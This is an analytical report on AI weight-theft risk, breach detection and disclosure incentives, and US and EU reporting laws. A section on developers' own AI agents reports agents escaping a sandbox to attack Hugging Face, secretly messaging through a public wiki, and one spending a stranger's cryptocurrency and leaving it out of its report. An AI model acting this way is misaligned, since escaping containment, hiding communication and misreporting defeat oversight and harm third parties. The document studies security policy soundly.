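Whether companies keep making useful admissions depends partly on the consequences for those that make them. Anthropic's August report is the best test so far, and reactions to it were mixed.

Specialists mostly approved of the disclosures. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it didn't have to disclose. Provided Anthropic wasn't silently omitting the worst, he thought moderately better of the company, since he would have expected mistakes at least as bad and wouldn't have expected to hear about them all.

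News coverage was less favorable. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* took its headline from Anthropic's admission. In December, when Anthropic disputed the security reviews, Faisal cited the August report against the company, under a heading with the claim that Anthropic's "own report concedes the gap". The article quoted no comparable admission from OpenAI, which had received the same rating.

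An example with invented numbers shows why the two audiences might react differently. Suppose a member of the public thinks a developer is equally likely to be able or unable to stop a state attacker, and that 40% of the developers that can't stop one admit it, while all other developers say nothing. An admission then reduces that person's confidence in the developer from 50% to zero, while silence raises it to about 63%, so a company that admits its weakness looks far worse than an equally weak competitor that stays silent.

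Now suppose that a specialist starts out with only 2% confidence that any developer can stop a state. If a company admits that it can't, the specialist's confidence in it falls by only two percentage points, while a competitor that stays silent rises only to about 3%. The specialist learns little about the company's security but something about its honesty. An admission therefore does less damage to a company's standing among people who already know how weak the industry is than among people who don't. This may be one reason why Anthropic says that no other developer could stop such attackers either. If readers believe this, they will lower their confidence in every developer, not just Anthropic.

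None of these reactions shows whether Anthropic gained or lost money. It published a second candid report six months after the first, which suggests that any harm from the first was bearable. But its policy requires regular Risk Reports, and they could become vaguer without breaking that rule.

Anthropic's sales or valuation after August wouldn't settle the matter, because the same report contained plenty of other news. The headline of Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) was about a stronger model that the company had no plans to release. Investors who reacted to the report may never have read the appendix on weights.

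An experiment with corporate buyers would be more informative. Researchers could show them descriptions of two AI suppliers, identical except that one admitted it couldn't stop a state attacker and the other didn't mention the subject. If buyers preferred the silent supplier, candour would be a commercial disadvantage. Researchers could then tell some of the buyers that no developer can stop such an attacker and see whether the preference disappeared. Competitors' behaviour would also be evidence. If OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI started to publish their own lists of attackers they can't stop, they would presumably have decided that Anthropic's honesty had helped it more than it hurt.

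## Whether a theft of model weights would be detected and made public

No frontier developer has publicly said that a state stole its weights. That is reassuring only to the extent that the public would have heard about a theft. Normally, the developer must first notice the theft, then tell someone, such as its staff, the police or a regulator, and the public must then find out. If half the thefts that reach each step get past it, only one in eight becomes public this way. A theft can also become public if an outsider spots and announces it, or if the thief posts the weights online.

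### Would the developer notice?

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes some of the best figures on how victims discover them. In the 2025 investigations covered by its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the victim noticed first in 52% of cases, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders alerted the victim in 34%, and in the remaining 14% the attackers announced themselves, as ransomware gangs do when they want payment. A spy agency has no reason to do that, and without those cases, victims found about 60% of the intrusions and outsiders about 40%.

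The median intrusion went unnoticed for 14 days, but the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had got IT jobs under false identities. Frontier developers face such applicants too. Constantin reports that Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that people using false identities had tried to get jobs there, and that it expected more to try. A spy on the payroll doesn't need to break in, and copying files may look like part of the job.

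An intruder who went unnoticed for 122 days would need to copy only about 190 kilobytes a second to take two terabytes of weights. A developer that relies on limiting outgoing data would have to set the limit below that speed to stop a typical spy from finishing before anyone noticed.

Even 122 days is probably too optimistic, because Mandiant can only measure intrusions that somebody found. If more than half of espionage intrusions are never found, the typical one stays hidden permanently.

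A company can also find an intruder without learning what the intruder took. Some espionage groups install a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on the devices that connect a company's network to the outside world. These devices store little evidence and can't run the usual detection software, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Intruders using BRICKSTORM stayed for an average of 393 days, while a standard policy is to keep activity logs for 90 days. Under that policy, a company that discovers an intruder on day 393 has no logs from the first 303 days, so it may never learn how the intruder got in or what they stole during that time. A developer in this position could truthfully say that it had found no evidence of weight theft.

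The 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's email service is a close parallel to weight theft, because it also began with someone copying a valuable file. A Chinese state-backed group obtained a signing key that let it forge logins. ITPro's *Microsoft slammed for "cascade of security failures" during 2023 email breach response* reports that the group got into mailboxes at 22 organisations. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major incidents for the government, found that Microsoft hadn't noticed the loss of the key. The US State Department, a Microsoft customer, saw odd activity in its mail records and reported it. When the Board published its findings in 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the group had got the key. Schneier's (2024) *US Cyber Safety Review Board on the 2023 Microsoft Exchange Hack* quotes the Board's conclusions that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's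 security culture was inadequate.

The theft of the key was discovered only because the thieves used it on Microsoft's own service, where a customer, the State Department, could see the effects. Someone who steals model weights can run them on computers that the developer and its customers never see, so even an outsider as alert as the State Department might not detect the theft.

On the other hand, weights are easier to watch than email, because they are very large and the developer knows exactly which files a thief would want. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026. Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems holding weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, and expanded monitoring of its machines. It also moved about 150 product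 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. These changes should make an unnoticed theft harder, but Anthropic didn't say how often its staff would now catch an attempt.

### Would it tell anyone?

Break-ins that companies hide are hard to study because they don't appear in the statistics. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared attacks that companies had disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies had withheld and outsiders had later discovered. In the month the news came out, share prices fell by about 0.7% at companies that had disclosed an attack and by about 3.6% at companies that had withheld one.

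Amir and colleagues think managers disclose minor attacks and withhold serious ones. From the two price falls, they estimate that managers disclose an attack once investors think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened. By then the share price has already fallen somewhat, so staying silent protects less of it. Investors in a frontier developer may never become that suspicious, because a weight theft needn't disrupt the service or expose customers.

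The gap between the two price falls could have other explanations. Investors may have been punishing the companies for hiding the attacks, and outsiders may be more likely to discover big attacks than small ones. The study also provides no direct evidence about attacks that are still secret.

Even so, the figures may help explain why a company would be tempted to hide an attack. If disclosure lowers the share price by 0.7% and exposure by someone else lowers it by 3.6%, hiding the attack is cheaper on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 19%. Disclosing a serious attack would probably cost more than 0.7%, so hiding it could be cheaper even at a higher chance of exposure. This calculation covers only the share price and ignores any legal duty to report.

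Researchers could also borrow a method that ecologists use to count fish. Suppose an intelligence agency knows of 40 break-ins and a security company knows of 30, with 12 on both lists. The security company has found 12 of the agency's 40, or 30%. If it has also found 30% of all break-ins, there must be about 100, of which 42 are on neither list. The method requires the two lists to be independent, but clumsy break-ins would tend to appear on both, which would make the estimate too low. There are too few known thefts from frontier developers to apply the method to them alone, but it could be used to estimate how many state intrusions into technology companies stay hidden.

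### OpenAI's intrusion of 2023

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), which carries a New York Times article based on two anonymous sources, says the hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and houses its models. Executives told employees at a meeting in April 2023, but they didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public found out in July 2024, about 15 months later.

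The executives kept quiet for two reasons. The hacker hadn't taken any information about customers or partners, and they believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they didn't consider the intrusion a threat to national security. The first reason would apply equally to a theft of weights, which contain no customer records. The second depended on knowing who the hacker was. The FBI was probably better placed than OpenAI to find that out, but the executives didn't ask it to. Nothing in the public record shows that they were wrong about him.

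The breach became public even though OpenAI had decided not to announce it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a manager who had warned the board that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to keep its secrets from China, had alluded to the breach on a podcast before the newspaper reported the details. This is some evidence that AI companies struggle to keep secrets. But OpenAI had told its employees about the breach at an all-hands meeting, and the news still took more than a year to become public. A company could tell only a handful of security staff and lawyers about a weight theft.

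### The listening device and the contractors

OpenAI handled a later incident differently. On about 30 September 2026, its staff found a recording device behind a television in an executive meeting room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI worked out that someone had installed it about two days earlier. The FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October, and prosecutors made the case public on 13 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) says OpenAI had reported the device to the FBI and fired him. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

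Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and no court has yet ruled on the charge. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) relays a defence claim that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete. In early December, Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that prosecutors wanted a judge to revoke his bond. A foreign government is therefore suspected of being behind the device, but this has not been established.

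News of the device passed all three gates in about two weeks, but news of a remote theft of weights would probably take much longer. The device was a physical object that somebody could find, and the suspect worked in the building. The FBI's arrest led to a court case, and court cases are usually public. The complaint didn't name OpenAI, but the company confirmed its involvement the same day. If hackers abroad had copied the weights, there might have been nobody to arrest and no complaint to unseal.

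In one incident at Anthropic, the weak point was detection. Someone outside the company told it in April 2026 that contractors were using its models without permission. The Next Web reports that a few people at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. The models they could use included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The flaw had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two of them. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

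Anthropic says that nobody took model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks. An API key lets someone use a model but not copy it, so the incident wasn't a near miss for weight theft. But Mythos Preview had been exposed for more than 200 times as long as Anthropic took to respond, so a developer's response time alone is a poor guide to how well it would cope with an intruder.

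Most of the other known lapses left something in public view. attacksurfaceai lists two from the spring of 2026, when Anthropic accidentally exposed information about Mythos Preview and the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. AI Frontiers adds that in July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. Outsiders can find mistakes like these without the company's help, but a state that stole weights would try to leave no evidence for them to find.

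The public record may also exaggerate how often outsiders are the first to notice. If companies and outsiders each discover 50 incidents, but companies publish 10 of theirs and outsiders publish 40, outsiders will account for 80% of the public cases despite finding only half of the incidents. The Mythos Preview case shows that Anthropic's monitoring could miss unauthorised use for weeks, but not how often that happens.

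### When the intruder was the company's own AI

In 2026 developers' own AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, also behaved unexpectedly. These incidents show how quickly developers noticed the behaviour and whether they told anyone. None involved stealing weights, so they don't show how well developers protected them.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an attack on its systems by OpenAI's agents. During a test, OpenAI's models had used an unknown flaw to escape a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the internet. Kahn (2026) argued in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* that the accounts published afterwards should make every company rethink how it secures its agents.

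In another case, outsiders found agents misbehaving on a public website. Fortune (2026) reports that, according to a group of independent researchers, OpenAI's agents used a little-visited German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months.

OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It found three incidents in which Claude models had got into real computer systems because internet access had mistakenly been left open in a contractor's test environment. Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but had generally run automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts. A review of one transcript in ten, for example, would have a 73% chance of missing all three incidents. Anthropic has since built a system that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a human.

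A developer can't rely on AI agents to report what they did. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a model that ran out of funds during a coding task, spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet, and left this out of its report.

These agents were in some ways easier to catch than a trained spy, because they attacked companies that were monitoring their own systems and posted messages on a public website. Developers still missed some of this activity, which is a bad sign for their chances of noticing an intrusion by a state. But the agents were often working in test environments, some of them run by other companies, and the systems that hold weights may have much better monitoring.

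The developers' willingness to report these incidents is more encouraging. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts, and OpenAI's led Anthropic to discover incidents that it had missed. A developer that announced an attempted weight theft might help its competitors in the same way, but it would have less reason to make the announcement. When an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim may go public anyway, so the developer gains by speaking first. That incentive is weaker when a state copies weights, because the developer may be the only victim that knows.

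### How much silence should reassure us

An outsider can combine the three gates and the shortcuts into *q*, the chance that a theft becomes public. Suppose the developer notices half of all thefts and reports 80% of those to someone, and half of the reported thefts become public. Without any shortcuts, *q* is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%.

If *p* is the chance of a theft before taking the silence into account, the chance after hearing nothing is

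*p*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *pq*)

Suppose *p*, the chance that a developer's weights have been stolen, is 30%. Out of 100 such developers, 30 have had their weights stolen and 70 haven't. If *q*, the chance that a theft becomes public, is 20%, six of the thefts become public and 24 stay secret. That leaves 94 developers with no publicly known theft, and 24 of them, or about 26%, have had their weights stolen. Hearing of no theft has lowered the estimate by only about four percentage points. If *q* is 90%, only three thefts stay secret, and the chance falls to about 4%.

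The table shows the chance of a theft after silence for other starting points. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Chance that a theft becomes public | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 29% | 59% |
| 20% | 8% | 26% | 55% |
| 50% | 5% | 18% | 43% |
| 90% | 1% | 4% | 13% |

When few thefts become public, the absence of news does little to settle disagreement about whether one has happened. If *q*, the chance that a theft becomes public, is 20%, hearing of no theft lowers an optimist's estimate from 10% to about 8% and a pessimist's from 60% to about 55%.

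For thefts by a capable state, *q* is probably much closer to 20% than to 90%. To reach 90% without shortcuts, about 97% of thefts would have to pass each gate. That is hard to believe even for the first gate, because Mandiant's figures show that victims were the first to notice only about half of the intrusions that anyone discovered. Experts also told RAND that the vast majority of top-level attacks they knew of had never become public, which again suggests a low *q*. Criminals may demand a ransom or try to sell the weights, so *q* should be higher for their thefts, and a lack of public reports is therefore stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by a state.

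The lack of public reports is even weaker evidence that no theft has happened in recent months. If a theft has only a 5% chance of becoming public within six months, someone who put the chance of a theft at 30% would lower it only to 29% after six months without a report.

The uncertainty is greater for the industry as a whole. Suppose five developers each have a 30% chance, independently, of having had their weights stolen. If *q* is 20% and nobody has reported a theft, there is still a 77% chance that at least one of the five has had its weights stolen. If *q* is 90%, the chance is 19%.

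A low *q* also makes strong security less profitable for the developer, since it shrinks the *dL* term in the earlier model.

### What would narrow the estimates

The first step, detection, is the easiest to measure. A developer could hire a team to copy a dummy file as large as its weights, without warning the staff who monitor the network, and record how often the staff noticed. If they caught 15 of 20 attempts, the best estimate of the detection rate would be 75%, with a plausible range of about 51% to 91%. That rate would apply to hired testers, and a state would presumably be caught less often. Developers could also say how long they keep their logs and whether the logs cover network devices. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days can't rule out a theft that happened last year.

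To learn whether companies disclose the intrusions they detect, researchers could anonymously survey current and former security staff, asking whether they knew of a serious intrusion that their employer had kept from the authorities. Because there are so few frontier developers, respondents might worry that their answers would identify them, so the survey might have to include cloud and chip companies too. Laws that require reporting would also let an authority compare companies' confidential reports with their public statements.

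RAND's experts gave no figure for how many attacks stay secret, and "the vast majority" could mean 80% or 99%. If the estimated chance of a theft started at 30%, the absence of a public report would lower that estimate to 26% in the first case and barely at all in the second. Intelligence agencies probably know the most about how often known intrusions become public. An agency could publish how many state intrusions into technology companies it had learned of in a given year, and how many were public three years later, without naming victims.

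The starting estimate of 30% needs evidence as well. Developers could report how many attempts by states to steal weights they had detected and how far each one got. An attempt they stopped at the first login would suggest a much lower risk than one that reached the systems holding the weights.

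## Whether disclosure duties and penalties make firms more secure

A developer can lose customers, investors and political goodwill when a theft becomes public. In the earlier formula, *L* is the size of that loss and *d* is the chance that the developer has to bear it. Disclosure laws are mostly meant to raise *d*, and fines are meant to raise *L*. How much they need to add depends on how severely customers and investors already punish a breach.

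### What a breach does to a share price

Economists usually measure market punishment with an event study, which compares a company's share return in the days around some news with the return expected from how the whole market moved. The difference is an estimate of what investors think the news cost the company.

The early studies found large losses. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) covers breaches from the first years of the commercial internet. The breached companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of the announcement, or about $1.65 billion each. Companies that sold security products gained 1.4%, presumably because investors expected them to get more orders.

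*The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) found only limited evidence that companies lost stock market value across its full sample of 43 breaches. Companies lost about 5% when someone had gained access to confidential data, but the other breaches led to no loss that could be distinguished from chance.

Later studies mostly found smaller losses. *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms* (Kamiya and colleagues, 2021) found a loss of roughly 1% when attackers took customers' personal financial information, and no significant loss otherwise. That 1% was still much more than the companies' direct expenses, such as investigations and legal fees, so investors seem to have expected reputational damage as well. *Much Ado about Nothing* (Richardson, Smith and Watson, 2019) found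 an average loss of less than 0.3%. Except after a few catastrophic breaches, the gap between the breached companies and similar companies disappeared within days.

The kinds of breaches in the samples also changed, so this doesn't prove that investors stopped caring. The early samples came from newspaper stories, and newspapers pick the worst breaches. Once American states began to require disclosure, the samples filled up with lost laptops and misdirected emails, which would have lowered the average even if investors judged each breach as harshly as before.

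Suppose a developer worth $500 billion faces the same choice as the company in the earlier example, where strong security costs $500 million, the direct loss from theft contributes $300 million, and *d* is 0.03. A 5% fall in the share price would make *L* $25 billion and *dL* $750 million, which alone exceeds the cost of strong security. A 1% fall would give the earlier total of $450 million, which is $50 million short. A 0.3% fall would add only $45 million, for a total of $345 million. But if half of all thefts became public, *d* would be 0.15, and even a 0.3% fall would bring the total to $525 million. A law that exposes more thefts could therefore make strong security worth its cost even if each disclosure lowers the share price only slightly.

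All these percentages come mainly from breaches that affected customers or interrupted a service, and a weight theft may do neither. If it does neither, customers have no credit cards to replace and no grounds to sue, so the market reaction could be close to zero. But the weights are the developer's main asset, and investors might fear a cheap foreign competitor or new government restrictions. I would expect a confirmed theft of a leading model to lower the share price more than a typical data breach does, but no event study of such a theft exists.

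Anthropic's stock market listing lets researchers track its share price. According to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026), the shares began trading on 19 November 2026, three months after the company had admitted that it couldn't stop the most capable state attackers. The opening jump doesn't show that investors dismissed the admission, since the offer price may already have reflected it. An event study of the Financial Times report on the security reviews would need to establish how the shares normally move, but the report came out after only two weeks of trading, which is far too little.

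Anthropic's managers are also less exposed to shareholder anger than most companies' managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, the co-founders' holding company has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust elects the majority of the board. A low share price would still make it harder to raise money and pay staff in stock, but outside shareholders couldn't vote the managers out.

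### What breach notification laws achieved

Since 2003, American states have required companies to tell people when someone steals their personal data. The states adopted these laws in different years, which let Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) estimate their effect in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* Using identity theft reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they compared the change in states that had just adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that hadn't. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

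The 6.1% effect is real but modest, and it may not come from better security. People who hear that a thief has their details can cancel cards and watch their bank statements, which prevents fraud even if the company changes nothing. The study can't separate the two explanations. Stolen model weights can't be cancelled like a card, so notification could help only by making firms more secure. The 6.1% therefore probably overstates what notification alone would do for AI security.

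An authority that receives a confidential report can warn other companies about the attacker, help the victim, and learn how often attacks succeed. But the victim bears the cost of reporting while the benefits go mostly to others, so the law has to require it. *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities* (Laube and Böhme, 2016) models a system in which the authority audits some companies and fines those with unreported breaches. But an auditor who finds an unreported breach can't tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it.

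If the authority fines companies that failed to notice a breach as well as those that hid one, it punishes some that were honest but unlucky, but excusing the companies that didn't notice rewards them for not noticing. Laube and Böhme found that it may be hard to set a fine at which the law does more good than harm, even on optimistic assumptions about how much the reports help. In a related 2015 model, they separated spending on detecting breaches from spending on preventing them, and found that some ways of enforcing a reporting duty would lead companies to move money from detection to prevention.

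A frontier developer could be strongly tempted to look less hard for intruders. A bank that discovers an intruder can freeze accounts and limit its losses, but a developer can't get stolen weights back, so noticing a theft mainly helps it protect the next model. As an invented example, suppose a theft has a 30% chance of happening this year, and a $5 million monitoring programme would raise the chance of noticing it from 50% to 80%. The programme then gives the developer a 9% chance of discovering a theft it would otherwise have missed. If each discovery is worth $100 million to the developer, the programme is worth $9 million, which is more than it costs, so the developer buys it.

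If the company must also report each discovery, and each report costs it $60 million in lawyers, investigations and lost business, a discovery is worth only $40 million. The programme is then worth $3.6 million, and a law-abiding developer no longer buys it. If the report stays confidential and costs $10 million, the programme is worth $8.1 million and the developer buys it again. Shifting the money into prevention would have some benefit, since a theft of weights is irreversible, but outsiders would know even less than before.

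### Would a silent theft have to be reported?

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a developer's newest model, and the developer finds clear evidence of the theft a few weeks later. The developer's own service is running normally, no customer data is missing, and nobody has yet used the stolen model to hurt anyone. American breach notification laws don't apply, because they cover personal data, but four newer sets of rules might.

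In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US public companies, adopted two cybersecurity rules. According to *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Rules 2026 Update* (2026), Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, the form for announcing important events, requires a company to publish the nature, scope, timing and likely impact of an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Item 106 of Regulation S-K requires companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk and who oversees it.

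These rules have covered Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, since 2023, and they cover Anthropic now that it is listed. In the test case, whether the developer must disclose depends on whether the loss is material. The developer could argue that it isn't, because it has lost no revenue. Anthropic would find that argument difficult because, according to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), its own filing describes model weights as high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage and theft. Alphabet has many other sources of income, so it could more plausibly decide that losing one model wasn't material.

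The four days run from the company's decision, not from the theft or its discovery. The company has to decide without unreasonable delay, but working out what an intruder took can reasonably take weeks. The US Attorney General can also postpone publication for reasons of national security or public safety, which could well apply to a theft by a foreign spy agency. These postponements can total up to 120 days, after which the SEC has to approve any further delay.

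Mayer Brown, a law firm, reports that five banking and securities associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to rescind both rules or narrow them significantly. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they complain that Item 106 gives outsized weight to one type of risk and makes companies disclose operational details. The SEC's next large proposal on company disclosure, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), would not change Item 106. Rescinding Item 1.05 might make little difference to banks, which already have to notify their own regulators of serious incidents. It would matter more for AI developers, because no other rule in this group would require public disclosure of a silent theft.

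**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law aimed specifically at frontier AI. Large developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and faster if someone is in imminent danger. But unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, counts only if it "results in death or bodily injury" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), so the law does not require the developer in the test case to report anything.

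The law also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", but a theft that hasn't yet caused harm wouldn't qualify. Even a collapse in the developer's share price wouldn't count, because a loss in the value of equity isn't damage to property under the bill, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. If criminals used the stolen model to kill someone two years later, the theft would become reportable, provided the developer could connect the death to the theft.

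**New York's RAISE Act.** New York came closer to requiring developers to report a silent theft, but later weakened the requirement. Under the version the legislature passed in June 2025, according to Alston & Bird, unauthorised disclosure of a model's weights could itself be a "safety incident" if it increased the risk of critical harm, and the developer had to report it within 72 hours of discovery. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing substantial changes with legislators. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

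Under New York's amended law, access to weights counts as an incident only if it causes harm, as Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* explains. The 72-hour deadline now runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. It is still much shorter than California's deadline, but it doesn't apply to the test case.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to protect them adequately against cyberattack and to report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. It gives signatories five days to send the EU's AI Office a confidential first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, explicitly including the theft of model weights. Developers could dispute whether some breaches are serious, but they would struggle to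 argue that the theft of their newest model is not.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the AI Act. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, such as death or damage to property, so Meta could argue that a theft with no visible effects isn't one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

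| Rule | Must the developer report the silent theft? | To whom | How fast | Does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Item 1.05 | Yes, if it is material to a listed company | Investors, in a public filing | Four business days after deciding it is material | Yes, though the Attorney General can delay it |
| SB 53 | No, unless someone dies or is injured | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | No |
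| RAISE Act (from 2027) | No, unless it causes harm | New York regulators | 72 hours after determining it occurred | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Almost certainly, for signatories | AI Office | Five days | No |
| Anthropic's proposal | Yes | A government agency | 15 days | No |

The last row is a proposal from Anthropic (2026), which published recommendations in June 2026 for regulating frontier developers, mainly for the US federal government. Any unauthorised exfiltration of a covered model's weights would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was injured. The 15-day reporting period would start when the developer discovered the theft, or facts that would lead it to reasonably believe one had occurred, so the developer couldn't delay the deadline until its investigators were certain. The agency would share reports with other federal bodies and national laboratories, but the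 reports would be exempt from public records laws.

Anthropic's definition also has a gap, because it covers exfiltration and malicious modification but not unauthorised access. A developer that finds an intruder in the systems holding its weights, but has already deleted the logs that would show whether anything was taken, might decide it has no reasonable belief that a theft occurred. California's definition includes unauthorised access but requires an injury. A definition that used California's list of events and, like Anthropic's, did not require harm would close both gaps.

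Anthropic, itself a developer, asked for a stricter definition than either state adopted. The request could be seen as self-serving, because confidential reports wouldn't embarrass Anthropic and the rule would bind its competitors too. It would also add little work, since Anthropic already owes a similar report in Europe. These are reasons to expect less resistance from the industry, but they don't justify rejecting the definition.

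### How far the law punishes false security claims

A company could obey every reporting rule and still mislead people about its defences. The best-known American attempt to punish this was against SolarWinds, whose network software Russian intelligence had used to get into US government agencies. The attack became public in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud, the first time it had taken a security chief to court over such claims.

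The case rested on the contrast between what SolarWinds published and what its staff wrote to each other. A security statement on its website described strong password rules and careful access controls, but in 2018 an engineer had warned that the company's remote access set-up was "not very secure" and that someone exploiting it could do almost anything unnoticed. Outsiders lack this kind of information about frontier developers. The SEC obtained it about SolarWinds only because a disastrous attack had given the agency a reason to investigate.

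In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He let the fraud claim about the website statement continue because the statement made specific assertions about passwords and access that the internal documents appeared to contradict. He dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because he considered them too general for an investor to rely on. He also rejected the argument that the company's risk warnings to investors were too vague, noting that very specific warnings might help attackers. In November 2025 the SEC dropped what remained of the case and can't bring it again. It said the decision didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases.

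No court therefore ever decided whether SolarWinds had committed fraud. The 2024 ruling did establish that statements on a company's website can expose it to a fraud claim, which matters for developers that publish long safety frameworks. But it also makes vague claims legally safer than precise ones. A developer runs little legal risk by promising "industry-leading protection", but could be sued if it says that every engineer needs a second person's approval and some don't. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to delete precise claims, which are far more useful to outsiders.

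SolarWinds did pay $26 million in 2022 to settle a lawsuit by its shareholders. In October 2024 the SEC fined four companies that the same hackers had broken into. Unisys was fined $4 million after describing the risk of intrusions as hypothetical when it knew it had already suffered two. The Unisys case is the more useful precedent for weight theft, because a listed developer that knew a state had its weights and kept warning investors that a theft "could" happen would be making the same mistake.

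Anthropic's filing contains about 94 pages of such warnings, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Besides the fake job applicants, Constantin notes a warning that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join. The warnings are probably accurate, because buyers of the shares can sue over a materially false statement in a registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. But the warnings reveal little about how secure a developer is, since it could print the same words whether its security was excellent or terrible.

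According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, California's law also prohibits a developer from lying about catastrophic risks from its models, how it manages them, or whether it follows its own published framework. That framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights, so a false claim about how it secures them could break the law even if nobody stole anything. The law exempts statements that the developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. This exemption would probably cover Anthropic's mistaken risk estimate of February 2026, which the company made before it knew about the missing filters. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

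### Protection for employees who speak up

None of these prohibitions works unless somebody finds the lie, and employees are the most likely to know about it. An engineer can see exceptions to the access rules and repairs that nobody has made. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that employees exposed 17% of the large American corporate frauds in their sample, more than either auditors or the SEC. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. This suggests that rewards matter as well as protection.

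SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the protection from retaliation covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor or a technician at a cloud partner wouldn't qualify.

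An engineer might learn that her employer has found a silent theft and kept it secret. The employer hasn't broken SB 53's reporting rule, because nobody is hurt. To be protected as a whistleblower, she would have to argue that the theft itself creates a specific and substantial danger, or that the company has since made a false statement about its security. She might well be right, but she would be risking her career on a legal argument. If the law required companies to report silent thefts, she would only have to show that hers hadn't reported one.

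New York offers her nothing extra. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that the final RAISE Act dropped the whistleblower protections and third-party audits in earlier drafts and lowered the fines. Federal securities law helps her more if her employer is listed. It protects employees who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and the SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Anthropic's employees gained these protections through the listing. But the protections cover reports that a company misled investors, not reports of weak security it never lied about.

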